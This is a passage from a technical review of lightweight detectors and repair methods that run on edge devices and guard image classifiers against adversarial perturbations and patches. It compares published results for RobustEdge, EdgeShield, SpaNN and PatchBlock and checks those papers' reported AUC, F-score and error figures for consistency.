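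That paper also reports that the AUC changes with K, which is odd because an AUC covers all thresholds. The figures probably come from the detector's yes-or-no decisions at a single threshold, which would make each AUC the average of the true-positive rate and the share of clean images that pass. At the paper's setting of K = 95, a detector that caught every attack would then score (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975, close to the 0.97 or 0.98 the paper reports for most gradient attacks. RobustEdge's AUC also varies with K, so the same may apply there. Scores calculated this way describe one operating point and can't show how the detector would perform at a much lower false-positive rate.

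### What the detector responds to

The detector learns to magnify some kinds of change in the pixels. The 2022 paper measured how much with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. The constant for a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so three layers that can each magnify a change fivefold can together magnify it at most 125-fold. The paper compared the trained detector with an untrained copy and with the first three layers of a VGG16 classifier. The constant rose steeply from layer to layer in the trained detector as the energies moved apart, but it hardly rose in the other two networks.

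The training targets make large first-layer weights almost unavoidable. A perturbation of at most 8/255 can change a filter's output by no more than 8/255 times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. To raise the first layer's energy from 0.1 to 0.9, that sum must average at least 25.5. A 3-by-3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, so their absolute values must average about 0.94, roughly ten times what standard software assigns before training. The layer doesn't have to reach its targets exactly, but reducing the loss moves it toward them.

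Designers of robust classifiers usually want a low Lipschitz constant, so that small perturbations stay small. The Yale detector uses a high one to make those perturbations easier to detect. This also explains why it works on attacks made with networks not used in its training, since it responds to traces in the pixels and many gradient attacks leave similar traces. Moitra and colleagues found that a detector trained on TinyImagenet worked on both CIFAR collections once they had reset its limits with 200 clean images from the new collection, but one trained on CIFAR-100 transferred poorly to TinyImagenet.

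FAB, one of the four components of AutoAttack, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The 2022 detector had an AUC of only 0.5 against it, no better than chance. According to the paper, this is because such small perturbations barely change the energy.

The paper reports AUCs of about 0.8 for four other attacks in the same test: Carlini-Wagner, Square Attack, AutoAttack and AutoAttack's version of PGD. These scores may reflect the test more than the perturbations. Standard versions of these attacks leave an image unchanged or nearly unchanged if the classifier already gets it wrong, and this classifier mislabelled 41% of clean images. If the detector caught every image that an attack had substantially altered and let through 95% of the rest, then 0.41 × 0.95, or 39%, of all images would pass and be misclassified. The paper reports an undetected error of exactly 39% for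 all four attacks when they came from the same type of network as the classifier.

### Attacks and ordinary noise

A detector that magnifies fine-grained changes may also react to unintended ones. Moitra and colleagues tested one such case, Gaussian noise, although they list it among the attacks. They added an independent random number to each pixel value, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which typically shifts a value by about 25 of its 255 steps. On CIFAR-100, the 16-bit detector flagged these images with an AUC of 0.973, about the same as for PGD, even though its training set contained no random noise.

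*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) notes that heat and poor lighting also cause this kind of noise in digital cameras. A phone with this detector could therefore block unaltered photographs taken in a dim room, at least if the noise were as heavy as in the test.

Moitra and colleagues count it as a success when a detector flags noise. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) instead counts this as a false positive that makes the detector less useful, and *Feature-Filter* (2021) argues that a good detector should treat naturally noisy images as benign.

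The noise also misleads the classifier, which is a reason to block noisy images. Without a detector, the classifier mislabelled 77% of the noisy CIFAR-100 images, and an operator may want to stop those whatever caused the noise. But it also mislabelled 38% of clean images, so the noise accounts for about half of the errors on noisy ones. A detector that blocks nearly all noisy images also blocks most of the 23% that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The case for blocking is weaker on TinyImagenet, where the noise raised the error rate from 47% to 71%.

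There is also a theoretical argument for treating noise and attacks together. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the errors they cause have the same origin. In a linear model, the error rate under noise determines the distance from a clean image to the nearest misclassified one. If the model misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest error lies at an L2 distance of 0.23 from the clean image. The neural networks tested in the paper came close to this relation.

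Their numbers also show a problem for a detector based on energy. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error, which is 0.23 away. Spread evenly over the image, that smaller distance is about one step out of 255 per pixel value. An attacker who finds such an error changes the picture far less than the noise does. A detector that responds to the amount of fine-grained change would catch the noise and miss the attack, which fits the 2022 AUCs of 0.98 for noise and 0.5 for FAB.

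Blocking images with milder random noise is harder to justify. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, shifted every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8/255. This raised a ResNet18 classifier's error on CIFAR-10 only from 8.92% to 9.41%, while a PGD attack with the same per-pixel limit raised it to 99.17%, so blocking such noisy images would offer almost no protection.

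RobustEdge might well block images with random shifts of up to 8 steps. These shifts have a typical size of 4.6 steps, slightly more than the 4-step limit of the weakest PGD attack in Moitra and colleagues' tests, which the detector caught with an AUC of 0.965. The detector might still distinguish random shifts from PGD attacks if PGD leaves a more regular pattern. Moitra and colleagues tested noise only at σ = 0.1, so their results don't show whether RobustEdge would block these images.

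Compression can confuse other detectors in a similar way. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that combines 24 measurements of how an image responds to attempts to clean it up. Recompressing a genuine image as a JPEG at quality 50 or 70 gave it nearly the same signature as an attack, and genuine low-quality JPEGs almost always triggered a false alarm. Stronger Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.05, did not resemble an attack in that test. Which harmless changes a detector mistakes for an attack therefore depends on what it measures, and a detector for a camera that compresses its pictures needs to be tested on compressed pictures.

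Some detectors do separate noise from attacks. Kalaria and colleagues trained a network to rebuild an image from the image itself and the class that the classifier predicts. Random noise rarely changes the predicted class, so the rebuilt image still matches the input. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the wrong label pushes the network toward drawing a dog, and the mismatch with the input reveals the attack. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.514 for random noise, close to the ideal of 0.5 for an input that the detector should ignore. It was 0.91 for FGSM but only 0.78 for PGD. The method needs the classifier's prediction, so it cannot serve as a standalone edge detector.

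*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.43% accuracy for its detector in a test with Gaussian noise from CIFAR-C, a standard collection of corrupted images. The paper concludes that the noise does not trigger the detector.

Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning the Chaos*, trained a detector to sort images into clean, attacked and accidentally noisy. On photographs of faces, it correctly classified 99.5% of PGD attacks and 91.33% of images with Gaussian noise. It also correctly classified 94.30% of images with speckle noise, which was not in its training data. Once trained, it works from the image alone, as an edge detector must. But it is a vision transformer, a type of network that usually has millions of weights, and its training starts from a copy of the classifier.

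## Edge detectors for adversarial patches

RobustEdge averages a layer's outputs over the whole image. This suits small perturbations that alter every part of the image, but not patches. If a patch covers 6% of the image and triples the activity there, the average rises by only 12%, and clean photographs probably differ from one another by more than that. Detectors for adversarial patches therefore look for a small region with unusually strong activity.

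### Why a patch stands out

Brown and colleagues trained their patch to work in any photograph, so it has to outweigh whatever else the picture shows. Many classifiers finish by averaging their features over all positions in the image, which in ResNet-50 form a 7-by-7 grid of 49. Suppose each position in a banana photograph supplies one point of evidence for "banana", and a patch takes over nine of them. The other 40 positions still supply 40 points, so the nine must supply more than 4.4 points each for "toaster" to outscore "banana". A perturbation spread across the whole image can shift all 49 positions slightly, so it doesn't need such large values at any one position.

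Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) quantified this argument in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. For ResNet-50 and patches covering 5% of the image, they estimated that a successful patch must change the features at its centre by at least 2.2 times the average size of the clean image's features. The estimate held for 99.2% of the images they tested. *PatchGuard* (2020) relies on the same effect. It uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, which forces the attacker to create a small region of abnormally high values.

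All this concerns a network's last layers, and a small device can usually run only the first few. Yu and colleagues found that the patch's effect grows with depth. Their ratio, which compares the patch with the average clean feature, was 1.05 in an early part of ResNet-50 and 3.39 at the end. This seems to favour late layers, although their earliest measurement comes after ten convolutional layers. A detector also has to distinguish the patch from the strongest features in clean images, and late layers may respond strongly to ordinary objects too.

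The first layers react instead to a patch's appearance. In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) observe that adversarial patches tend to be highly textured and look unlike natural images. Early layers respond to edges and colour contrasts, so a dense pattern of strong colours can activate many filters in the same place. Each value in the second layer of VGG-16 depends on only 5 by 5 pixels, too few to recognise an object. A detector that uses this layer therefore responds to the patch's texture, and *ScaleCert* (2021) considers an attacker who tries to tone that texture down.

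### EdgeShield: the strongest point in an early layer

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeShield*, built an edge detector from the first two convolutional layers of VGG-16. They used the layers of the ready-trained network unchanged, so the detector needs no training of its own. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the second layer produces 64 channels, each with one activation per pixel position. EdgeShield averages the channels at every position (h, w) and takes the largest average:

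A(h, w) = (1/64) · Σ F_i(h, w), I = max A(h, w).

The device discards the image if I is above a threshold Θ and otherwise sends it to the cloud classifier. To set Θ, Zhong and colleagues computed I for clean images only and chose the value that I did not exceed for 95% of them. For the second layer, Θ was 4.48.

The grid below shows invented activations, averaged across channels, for a tiny image with a patch at row 3, column 4. If there were only three channels, with activations of 9, 7 and 2 at that position, the average would be 6.0.

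| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Row 2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Row 3 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | **6.0** |
| Row 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The largest value is 6.0, which is above 4.48, so the device blocks the image. Without the patch, the value at that position might be 0.8. The largest value would then be 2.9, and the device would send the image.

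EdgeShield meets all three conditions for a standalone edge detector. It uses two layers from VGG-16 regardless of which classifier runs in the cloud, so the operator can replace the cloud classifier without changing the device. The two layers have about 38,600 weights, roughly six and a half times as many as RobustEdge, and run 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast as the complete VGG-16.

### What EdgeShield's scores mean

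For the test, Zhong and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' method to train separate patches against each of five networks. Each patch measured 54 by 54 pixels, about 6% of the image. The patches cut VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.3% to 0.8% and ResNet-50's from 80.1% to 14.7%. MobileNetV2 was the most resistant, with accuracy falling from 71.2% to 34.0%. Half the test images had a patch and half were clean. The table gives EdgeShield's score when it reads different layers of VGG-16.

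| Patch trained against | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 55.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The paper calls these figures both "detection rate" and "F-score", which are different things. The F-score combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged images that really are adversarial. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f give

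F = 2t / (1 + t + f).

EdgeShield's threshold sets f at about 0.05. Even a detector that caught every patch would then score only 2/2.05, or 97.6%. Seventeen of the 20 scores in the table lie just below or at that ceiling. This suggests that they are F-scores, since a true-positive rate would have no reason to stop there. (A score can go slightly over the ceiling if fewer than 5% of the clean test images exceed the threshold.)

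Read this way, the scores at layer two mean EdgeShield caught at least 99.6% of the patched images, whichever network the attacker had trained the patch against. The score of 55.5 at layer four corresponds to a true-positive rate of only about 40%, and the two scores near 89 correspond to about 84%.

Zhong and colleagues say patches are easier to detect in early layers because a patch's influence spreads over a larger area in deeper ones, which weakens it at any single point. That can't be the whole explanation, because the four patches other than the MobileNetV2 one were as easy to detect at layer four as at layer one. The MobileNetV2 patch also did the least damage to the network it targeted, so it may be a milder pattern. In addition, MobileNetV2 caps many of its activations at 6, and a patch can't raise those any further.

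The same patch was also hard to detect when Zhong and colleagues built the detector from other networks. The score was 84.7 with ResNet-50's first layer and 57.4 with InceptionV3's, which correspond to true-positive rates of about 77% and 42%. Even MobileNetV2's own first layer reached only 83.2. Of the layers tested, only the second layer of VGG-16 gave a detector that reliably caught all five patches. They chose that layer after seeing these results, so the detector could do worse on a new patch.

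EdgeShield blocks about one clean image in 20 by design, and the paper gives no true-positive rate for a stricter limit such as one in 100. The one-in-20 rate also depends on the device's pictures resembling those in ImageNet. A camera facing shop signs or printed posters might record many sharp, colourful patterns, and EdgeShield might then block far more clean images. The operator could correct for this by resetting the threshold with clean pictures from that camera, although a higher threshold might let more patches through.

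### Several patches in one image

Placing more than one patch in a scene defeats some detectors that check suspect regions one at a time. Themis, for example, covers a region with strong first-layer activity and raises an alarm if the classifier's answer changes. If two patches both push the classifier towards a wrong class, covering one may leave the wrong answer in place, so Themis raises no alarm.

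In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) tested Themis and their own detector, also called SpaNN, on clean and adversarial ImageNet images. Each patch was 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. Themis sorted 97.7% of images correctly when the adversarial ones had one patch, but only 63.9% with two patches and 57.8% with four. Guessing would score 50%. SpaNN scored 96.7%, 96.6% and 97.3%. These figures count only attacks that fooled the classifier. SpaNN did about as well on patches that failed to fool the classifier, but Themis missed most of them because covering a harmless patch rarely changes the classifier's output.

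SpaNN adds up the channels at each position in the first convolutional layer of the classifier it protects. It applies 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the largest value in the image, and marks the positions that reach each one. In the grid above, the 50% threshold marks only the patch, because no other value reaches 3.0. In the clean version, the 50% threshold is 1.45 and marks three positions. A patch therefore changes how quickly the marked positions disappear as the threshold rises.

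At each threshold, SpaNN groups neighbouring marked positions into clusters and records four numbers:

- how many positions it marked
- how many clusters they form
- the average distance between positions in a cluster
- how much that distance varies between clusters

A small neural network turns the resulting 80 numbers into a detection score. None of these steps requires a particular number of patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the network only on images with one patch, and it still recognised images with two or four.

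EdgeShield should also detect images with several patches, since a single strong point is enough to trigger it and a second patch doesn't hide the first. But Zhong and colleagues tested only one patch per image, and an attacker might spread the effect over several milder patches that each stay below the threshold.

SpaNN would fit in a phone's memory. Its final network has about 417,000 parameters, which take up about 417 kilobytes at one byte each, and the first layer of ResNet-50 adds fewer than 10,000 weights. SpaNN is about 35 times the size of RobustEdge and too large for many microcontrollers.

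Byrd Victorica and colleagues timed SpaNN on server processors and a data-centre graphics card, so its speed on a phone is an open question. The clustering runs once per threshold, so the time grows almost in proportion to the number of thresholds. Using 10 thresholds instead of 20 lowered the accuracy for single patches on ImageNet only from 96.6% to 95.8%, which would be a sensible way to save time on a device. Clean images take slightly longer than patched ones, which is inconvenient for a camera that captures mostly clean images.

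SpaNN is also an attached detector, so the operator might have to retrain its final network whenever the classifier changes. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suggest that SpaNN may work to some extent without retraining, but they leave that question to future work. Their version trained without adversarial images scored 93.8% on single patches, so retraining might at least not require new attacks.

### PatchBlock: repairing the suspect region

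EdgeShield and SpaNN decide whether an image contains a patch. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the patch so that the classifier can still process the image. It runs on the device's main processor before the image reaches the classifier, and it needs no information about the classifier.

It first cuts the image into windows of 50 by 50 pixels and compares each window with its neighbours using mutual information:

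I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing the pixel values in one place helps predict those in another. Suppose each pixel is equally likely to be dark or bright. The mutual information between neighbouring pixels is 1 bit if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high values where windows overlapped a patch. How PatchBlock uses these values is less clear, because the published pseudocode passes the windows straight to the next stage without computing mutual information.

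That next stage is an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. It cuts the data into smaller and smaller groups and counts the cuts needed to separate each item from the rest. If five windows have the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, a random first cut between 1.0 and 3.0 has an 85% chance of isolating the last one, because the gap before it covers 1.7 of the range of 2.0. The other windows usually need several cuts.

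Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues (2023), in *ODDR*, an earlier and slower version of the defence, convert the count into a score:

s = 2^(−E(h)/c(n)).

E(h) is the average number of cuts for the window over many random trees, and c(n) is the number expected for an ordinary item among n. An ordinary window scores about 0.5, and the window with the value 3.0 scores about 0.73. PatchBlock speeds up the search by choosing cuts that leave two compact, widely separated groups.

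To repair a suspect window, PatchBlock applies singular value decomposition to its matrix of pixel values, which splits the matrix into simple patterns and gives each one a weight. PatchBlock keeps the patterns with the largest weights until they reach 85–90% of the total, and drops the rest. For example, a window of four pixels might have 110 and 90 in its top row and 90 and 110 in its bottom row. This is an even grey of 100 plus a faint checkerboard, with weights of 200 and 20. The grey accounts for 91% of the total weight, so if the target is 90%, PatchBlock drops the checkerboard and all four pixels become 100.

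### How much accuracy the repair restores

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on ImageNet against Brown and colleagues' patch and a similar attack, LaVAN. The table gives the share of images that three classifiers labelled correctly on a laptop. ViT-16 is a vision transformer, and the other two are convolutional networks.

| Attack | Classifier | No patch, no repair | Patch, no repair | Patch, after repair |
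|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | VGG-19 | 75.4% | 0.45% | 62.05% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | ResNet-50 | 79.45% | 3.0% | 68.65% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | ViT-16 | 83.85% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| LaVAN | VGG-19 | 75.65% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| LaVAN | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 6.0% | 72.3% |
| LaVAN | ViT-16 | 82.4% | 5.8% | 73.1% |

The repair restores most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy is still 6 to 13 percentage points lower than on clean images. This may be because some of the patch's influence remains, or because the patch and the repair hide part of the object.

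Another test used AdvYOLO, a patch that stops an object detector from finding people. PatchBlock raised the result from 14.28% to 92.86% on one image collection and from 17.07% to 100% on another. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the tests may have included as few as 14 and 41 images. The first two percentages equal 2/14 and 13/14, and the third equals 7/41.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compare PatchBlock's 68.65% on ResNet-50 with results for other defences, including 59.6% for Yu and colleagues' method. Yu and colleagues report the same figure in their own paper, where they trained the patch against the defended network. The patches in the PatchBlock test do not appear to have been trained against PatchBlock, so the comparison favours PatchBlock.

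The PatchBlock paper describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal but gives no figure for clean images after repair. This omission matters because, according to its pseudocode, PatchBlock always repairs a fixed share of the windows, those with the highest outlier scores, so it alters clean images too. ODDR, which repairs a region only if enough suspect windows lie together, lowered the accuracy of three classifiers on clean ImageNet photographs by 1.0 to 1.4 points. PatchBlock's loss could be larger or smaller, since it uses bigger windows and chooses them differently.

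### Blocking compared with repair

When EdgeShield wrongly flags a clean image, the user gets no answer, but if PatchBlock wrongly repairs part of one, the classifier will often still give the right answer, as long as the repair leaves enough of the picture intact.

Erasing the suspect region doesn't meet that requirement because, as *Jujutsu* (2021) points out, it also removes useful parts of the picture. Yu and colleagues tested an older defence, Digital Watermarking, which erases the areas that most influence the classifier. In a clean image these are often parts of the object itself, and ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 42.4%. Singular value decomposition instead keeps the region's broad shapes and colours. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests of ODDR, it improved accuracy by up to 15% over filling the region with its lowest, highest or average pixel value, and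 it helped most when ODDR had flagged a clean region by mistake.

Whether to repair or block patched images depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than none. Of 1,000 pictures with Brown and colleagues' patch, ResNet-50 would label about 687 correctly and 313 wrongly after PatchBlock's repair. It would mislabel about 205 of the 1,000 even without a patch, so the attack still adds roughly 108 errors. EdgeShield would block nearly all 1,000 if it performed as it did in its own test. That would prevent almost all the errors, but the user would also lose the 687 correct answers that repair would give. A door lock that recognises faces should probably block patched images, while an app that identifies plants could repair them.

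PatchBlock meets the first two conditions for a standalone edge detector but not the third, because it repairs images but never withholds them. This made no difference in the published tests, where the classifier ran on the same device. With a cloud classifier, the device would still transmit every attacked image, and any patch that survived the repair would reach the classifier.

A device could combine the two methods by running EdgeShield first and repairing only the images it flags. About 95% of clean images would then reach the cloud unaltered, and the position of the strongest activation would show where to start the repair. *Jujutsu* also detects before it repairs, but it finds suspect regions by measuring their influence on the classifier's output, which a device without the classifier cannot do.

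## How much the detector reduces the classifier's exposure

The case for putting a detector on the edge device rests on four premises:

1. Attacks leave a trace in the pixels.
2. A model small enough for the device can recognise that trace.
3. The attacker cannot remove the trace and still fool the classifier.
4. Every image on its way to the classifier passes the detector.

Few adversarial images reach the cloud classifier if all four conditions hold, but attacks can get through if even one fails. The last two conditions concern an attacker who studies the detector or bypasses it. Researchers can test the first two with ordinary attack images, made without regard to any detector, and the published results for RobustEdge and EdgeShield come from tests with such images.

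### Do attacks leave a trace?

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) shows that AutoAttack's perturbations systematically change the frequency content of CIFAR-10 images, meaning the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up each image. A detector can use these changes even though the perturbations have no obvious pattern when viewed as pictures.

The trace gets weaker as the budget shrinks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports results for AutoAttack at several budgets, with and without detection. In one set of tests at ε = 4/255, the attack fooled the classifier on 99.9% of images without detection. With detection, between 1.3% and 17.3% of images both escaped detection and fooled the classifier, depending on which of four detectors was used. At ε = 1/255, the attack fooled the classifier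 on only 73.7% of images without detection, but the share that both escaped detection and fooled it rose for all four detectors, to between 14.5% and 27.0%.

In the tests of *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, the detector only slightly reduced errors from FAB, an attack that makes minimal perturbations. FAB images made on a VGG19 network caused a VGG19 classifier to err 99% of the time without a detector and 92% of the time with one.

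In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who did not try to evade them. The trace an attack leaves therefore depends on the attack and its strength. The first premise holds for attacks that use most of a large perturbation budget, such as FGSM and PGD at ε = 4/255 or more, but becomes less reliable as the perturbation shrinks.

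### RobustEdge compared with the same system undefended

For these larger perturbations, RobustEdge shows that about 6,000 weights are enough. Moitra and colleagues compared two systems with the same cloud classifier, one with the detector on the device and one without. They measured the undetected error, the share of adversarial images that pass the detector and then fool the classifier. Without a detector, every image passes, so this error is the classifier's error rate under attack. The table gives the results for the 16-bit detector, with a VGG19 classifier for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet18 for TinyImagenet.

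| Attack | CIFAR-100, no detector | CIFAR-100, with detector | TinyImagenet, no detector | TinyImagenet, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 82% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 95% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 89% | 6% | 94% | 10% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | 69% | 13% | 77% | 18% |

The detector also blocks some clean images, which lowers accuracy on them from 62% to 59% on CIFAR-100 and from 53% to 50% on TinyImagenet. The 12-bit detector lowers accuracy by the same amount and lets slightly more adversarial images through: 8% for Carlini-Wagner and 15% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, and 15% and 20% on TinyImagenet.

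Several of these numbers are inconsistent with each other. Taken at face value, they suggest that a tiny detector removes essentially all the damage from simple gradient attacks and most of the damage from harder ones.

### Checking the figures against each other

Take Carlini-Wagner on TinyImagenet. The undetected error falls from 94% to 10%, so the detector must have blocked at least 84 of every 100 attack images. If it blocked harmless and harmful ones at the same rate, it blocked about 89. Moitra and colleagues set the threshold so that about 8% of clean images exceed it. A detector that catches 89% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 8% has an AUC of at least

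0.92 × 0.89 = 0.82,

because the curve of true-positive against false-positive rate never falls as it moves right from that point. Even with 84% caught, the AUC would be at least 0.77. The reported AUC is 0.70.

Moitra and colleagues report an F-score of 0.628, which corresponds to a true-positive rate of about 49% at a false-positive rate of 8%. The AUC implies almost the same true-positive rate, 48%, if they calculated it from yes-or-no decisions at one threshold, as other results suggest they did. A detector that blocks only 49 of 100 attack images could not bring the undetected error below 45%, let alone to 10%.

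A likely explanation is that the two sets of scores cover different images. The TinyImagenet classifier mislabels 47% of clean images, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has no need to change those. Suppose the detector flags 8% of the unchanged images, as it would any clean image, and 86% of the changed ones. Overall it then flags

0.47 × 0.08 + 0.53 × 0.86 = 0.49,

which matches the F-score. The 86% is close to the 89% that the undetected error implies. The same calculation on CIFAR-100 gives 93% of the changed images from the F-score and 93% from the undetected error. So Moitra and colleagues may have computed the AUC and F-score over all the images and the undetected error over only those the attack had changed. That would contradict their definition, which covers all adversarial inputs. It would arguably be the better measure of harm, though, since the classifier would have mislabelled the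 unchanged images without any attacker.

This explanation does not work for AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, where the detector caught 93% of the changed images according to the F-score but 81% according to the undetected error. The undefended error of 69% is also low for AutoAttack at ε = 16/255, which normally fools an undefended classifier almost every time. In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, AutoAttack fooled a VGG19 classifier 100% of the time when the images were made on a VGG19, and 69% of the time when they were made on a MobileNetV2. Moitra and colleagues may therefore have used images from a different network in this one test, in which case the fall from 69% to 13% is for a transferred attack. For AutoAttack images made on the classifier's own type of network, the best available figure is the fall in error from 100% to 39% with the 2022 detector, although most of that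 39% may be images the classifier already got wrong.

The results table probably also contains copying errors. The 16-bit and 12-bit detectors have identical F-scores on all ten attacks and both image collections, although their AUCs differ. For Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100, the undefended error is 89% in the 16-bit rows and 85% in the 12-bit rows, but the two should match because the undefended system has no detector.

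The zeros for PGD are also uncertain. On TinyImagenet, the F-score for PGD at ε = 4/255 is 0.936, which at a false-positive rate of 8% means the detector missed about 5% of the attack images. The undetected error can be zero only if the classifier labelled all of those images correctly. These discrepancies don't change the main result for PGD and FGSM, which is a very large reduction. They matter more for Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, where the true undetected error could be several times the reported one.

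The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 59% means the detector blocked about 5% of the clean images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The F-scores for the easiest attacks suggest a false-positive rate of 8% or 9%. The early exits could account for a rate near 5%, but then the F-scores should be higher.

### Attacks from other networks, and other pictures

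Moitra and colleagues tested detectors against attacks built on a substitute network. They trained three TinyImagenet detectors, each on PGD images made with a different network (MobileNetV2, ResNet18 or VGG16), and tested each detector on attacks made with the other two networks.

| Attack | AUC across the six combinations |
|---|---|
| FGSM and its variants | 0.97–0.98 |
| PGD with an L∞ budget | 0.97–0.98 |
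| PGD with an L2 budget | 0.92–0.97 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.67–0.75 |
| Square Attack | 0.67–0.75 |
| AutoAttack | 0.67–0.75 |

The AUC depends on the type of attack, and changing the network hardly affects it. When the attack images came from the same network as the training images, the AUC was 0.70 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.71 for AutoAttack, within the same range of 0.67 to 0.75. If these AUCs also come from a single threshold with 8% false positives, the detector flagged between 42% and 58% of the attack images. Some of the unflagged images may again be ones that the attack never changed. Moitra and colleagues do not report the undetected error for this test, so the detector's effect on the classifier is unknown.

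When Moitra and colleagues transferred their detector from TinyImagenet to the two CIFAR datasets, it had an AUC above 0.9 for gradient attacks and above 0.7 for score-based attacks. It transferred poorly from CIFAR-100 to TinyImagenet, but *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* reports that its nearly identical detector transferred reasonably well in that direction.

A detector trained on 40% of TinyImagenet did about as well as one trained on all of it, so an operator could probably train a detector on a modest sample of a camera's own pictures. This would be sensible because the test images were tiny, and the published results do not show how the detector would perform on a phone's photographs.

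### Comparison with attached detectors

Moitra and colleagues found that moving the detector to the device loses very little accuracy for PGD, even though the detector can no longer use the classifier's activations. The table gives each detector's AUC and its number of weights as a multiple of RobustEdge's.

| Detector | Images | PGD, ε = 4/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | not reported | 312× |
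| Sterneck and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 1 | 98× |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | not reported | 338× |
| DetectX | CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.895 | 0.3× |
| RobustEdge | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1× |
| Sterneck and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 1 | 98× |
| DetectX | CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.3× |
| RobustEdge | CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1× |

Sterneck and colleagues' attached detector scores slightly higher than RobustEdge in every direct comparison. At these levels, false alarms probably explain the gap. If RobustEdge's AUC is calculated from a single threshold that 4% of clean images exceed, it can be no higher than 0.98, even if RobustEdge catches every attack.

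The detectors rank differently when the attacker uses a different network from the one used to train them. Moitra and colleagues trained the detectors with a VGG19 and attacked with PGD images generated on a ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, RobustEdge had a higher AUC than DetectX and the detector by Sterneck and colleagues, probably because RobustEdge responds to traces of the attack in the pixels.

The detectors' weight counts are hard to compare. DetectX's 0.3× corresponds to about 1,800 weights, roughly the size of a VGG network's first layer, but *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* lists the same detector at 500,000. For the larger attached detectors, most of the weights seem to belong to classifier layers that the cloud has to run anyway, so the multiples overstate the extra burden on the cloud. A device would have to store all of those weights.

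### What EdgeShield's results imply for the classifier

Zhong and colleagues report how well EdgeShield detects patches, but not how often the protected classifier is wrong, which has to be estimated from their other figures. Based on its scores at the chosen layer, EdgeShield would catch at least 99.6% of patched images if it blocked 5% of clean ones. Even if every missed patch fooled the classifier, the undetected error would be at most about 0.4%. The last column of the table assumes that the detector blocks 5% of clean images regardless of whether the classifier would label them correctly.

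| Classifier | Error on patched images, no detector | Accuracy on clean images, no detector | Accuracy on clean images, with detector (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2% | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.3% | 80.1% | 76.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 66.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| InceptionV3 | 90.5% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 92.6% | 81.3% | 77.2% |

The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If EdgeShield blocked only 4% of the clean test images, the same score for the VGG-16 patch would mean that it missed about 1.4% of patched images, which would still be a very large reduction from 99.2%. The result covers only five patches, all of the same size and made with the same method. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note in their survey that defences tend to work against particular types of attack and that no single defence covers them all. A device that has to stop both perturbations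 and patches would probably need a detector for each, and their false alarms would add up, except for images that both flag.

### When attacks are rare

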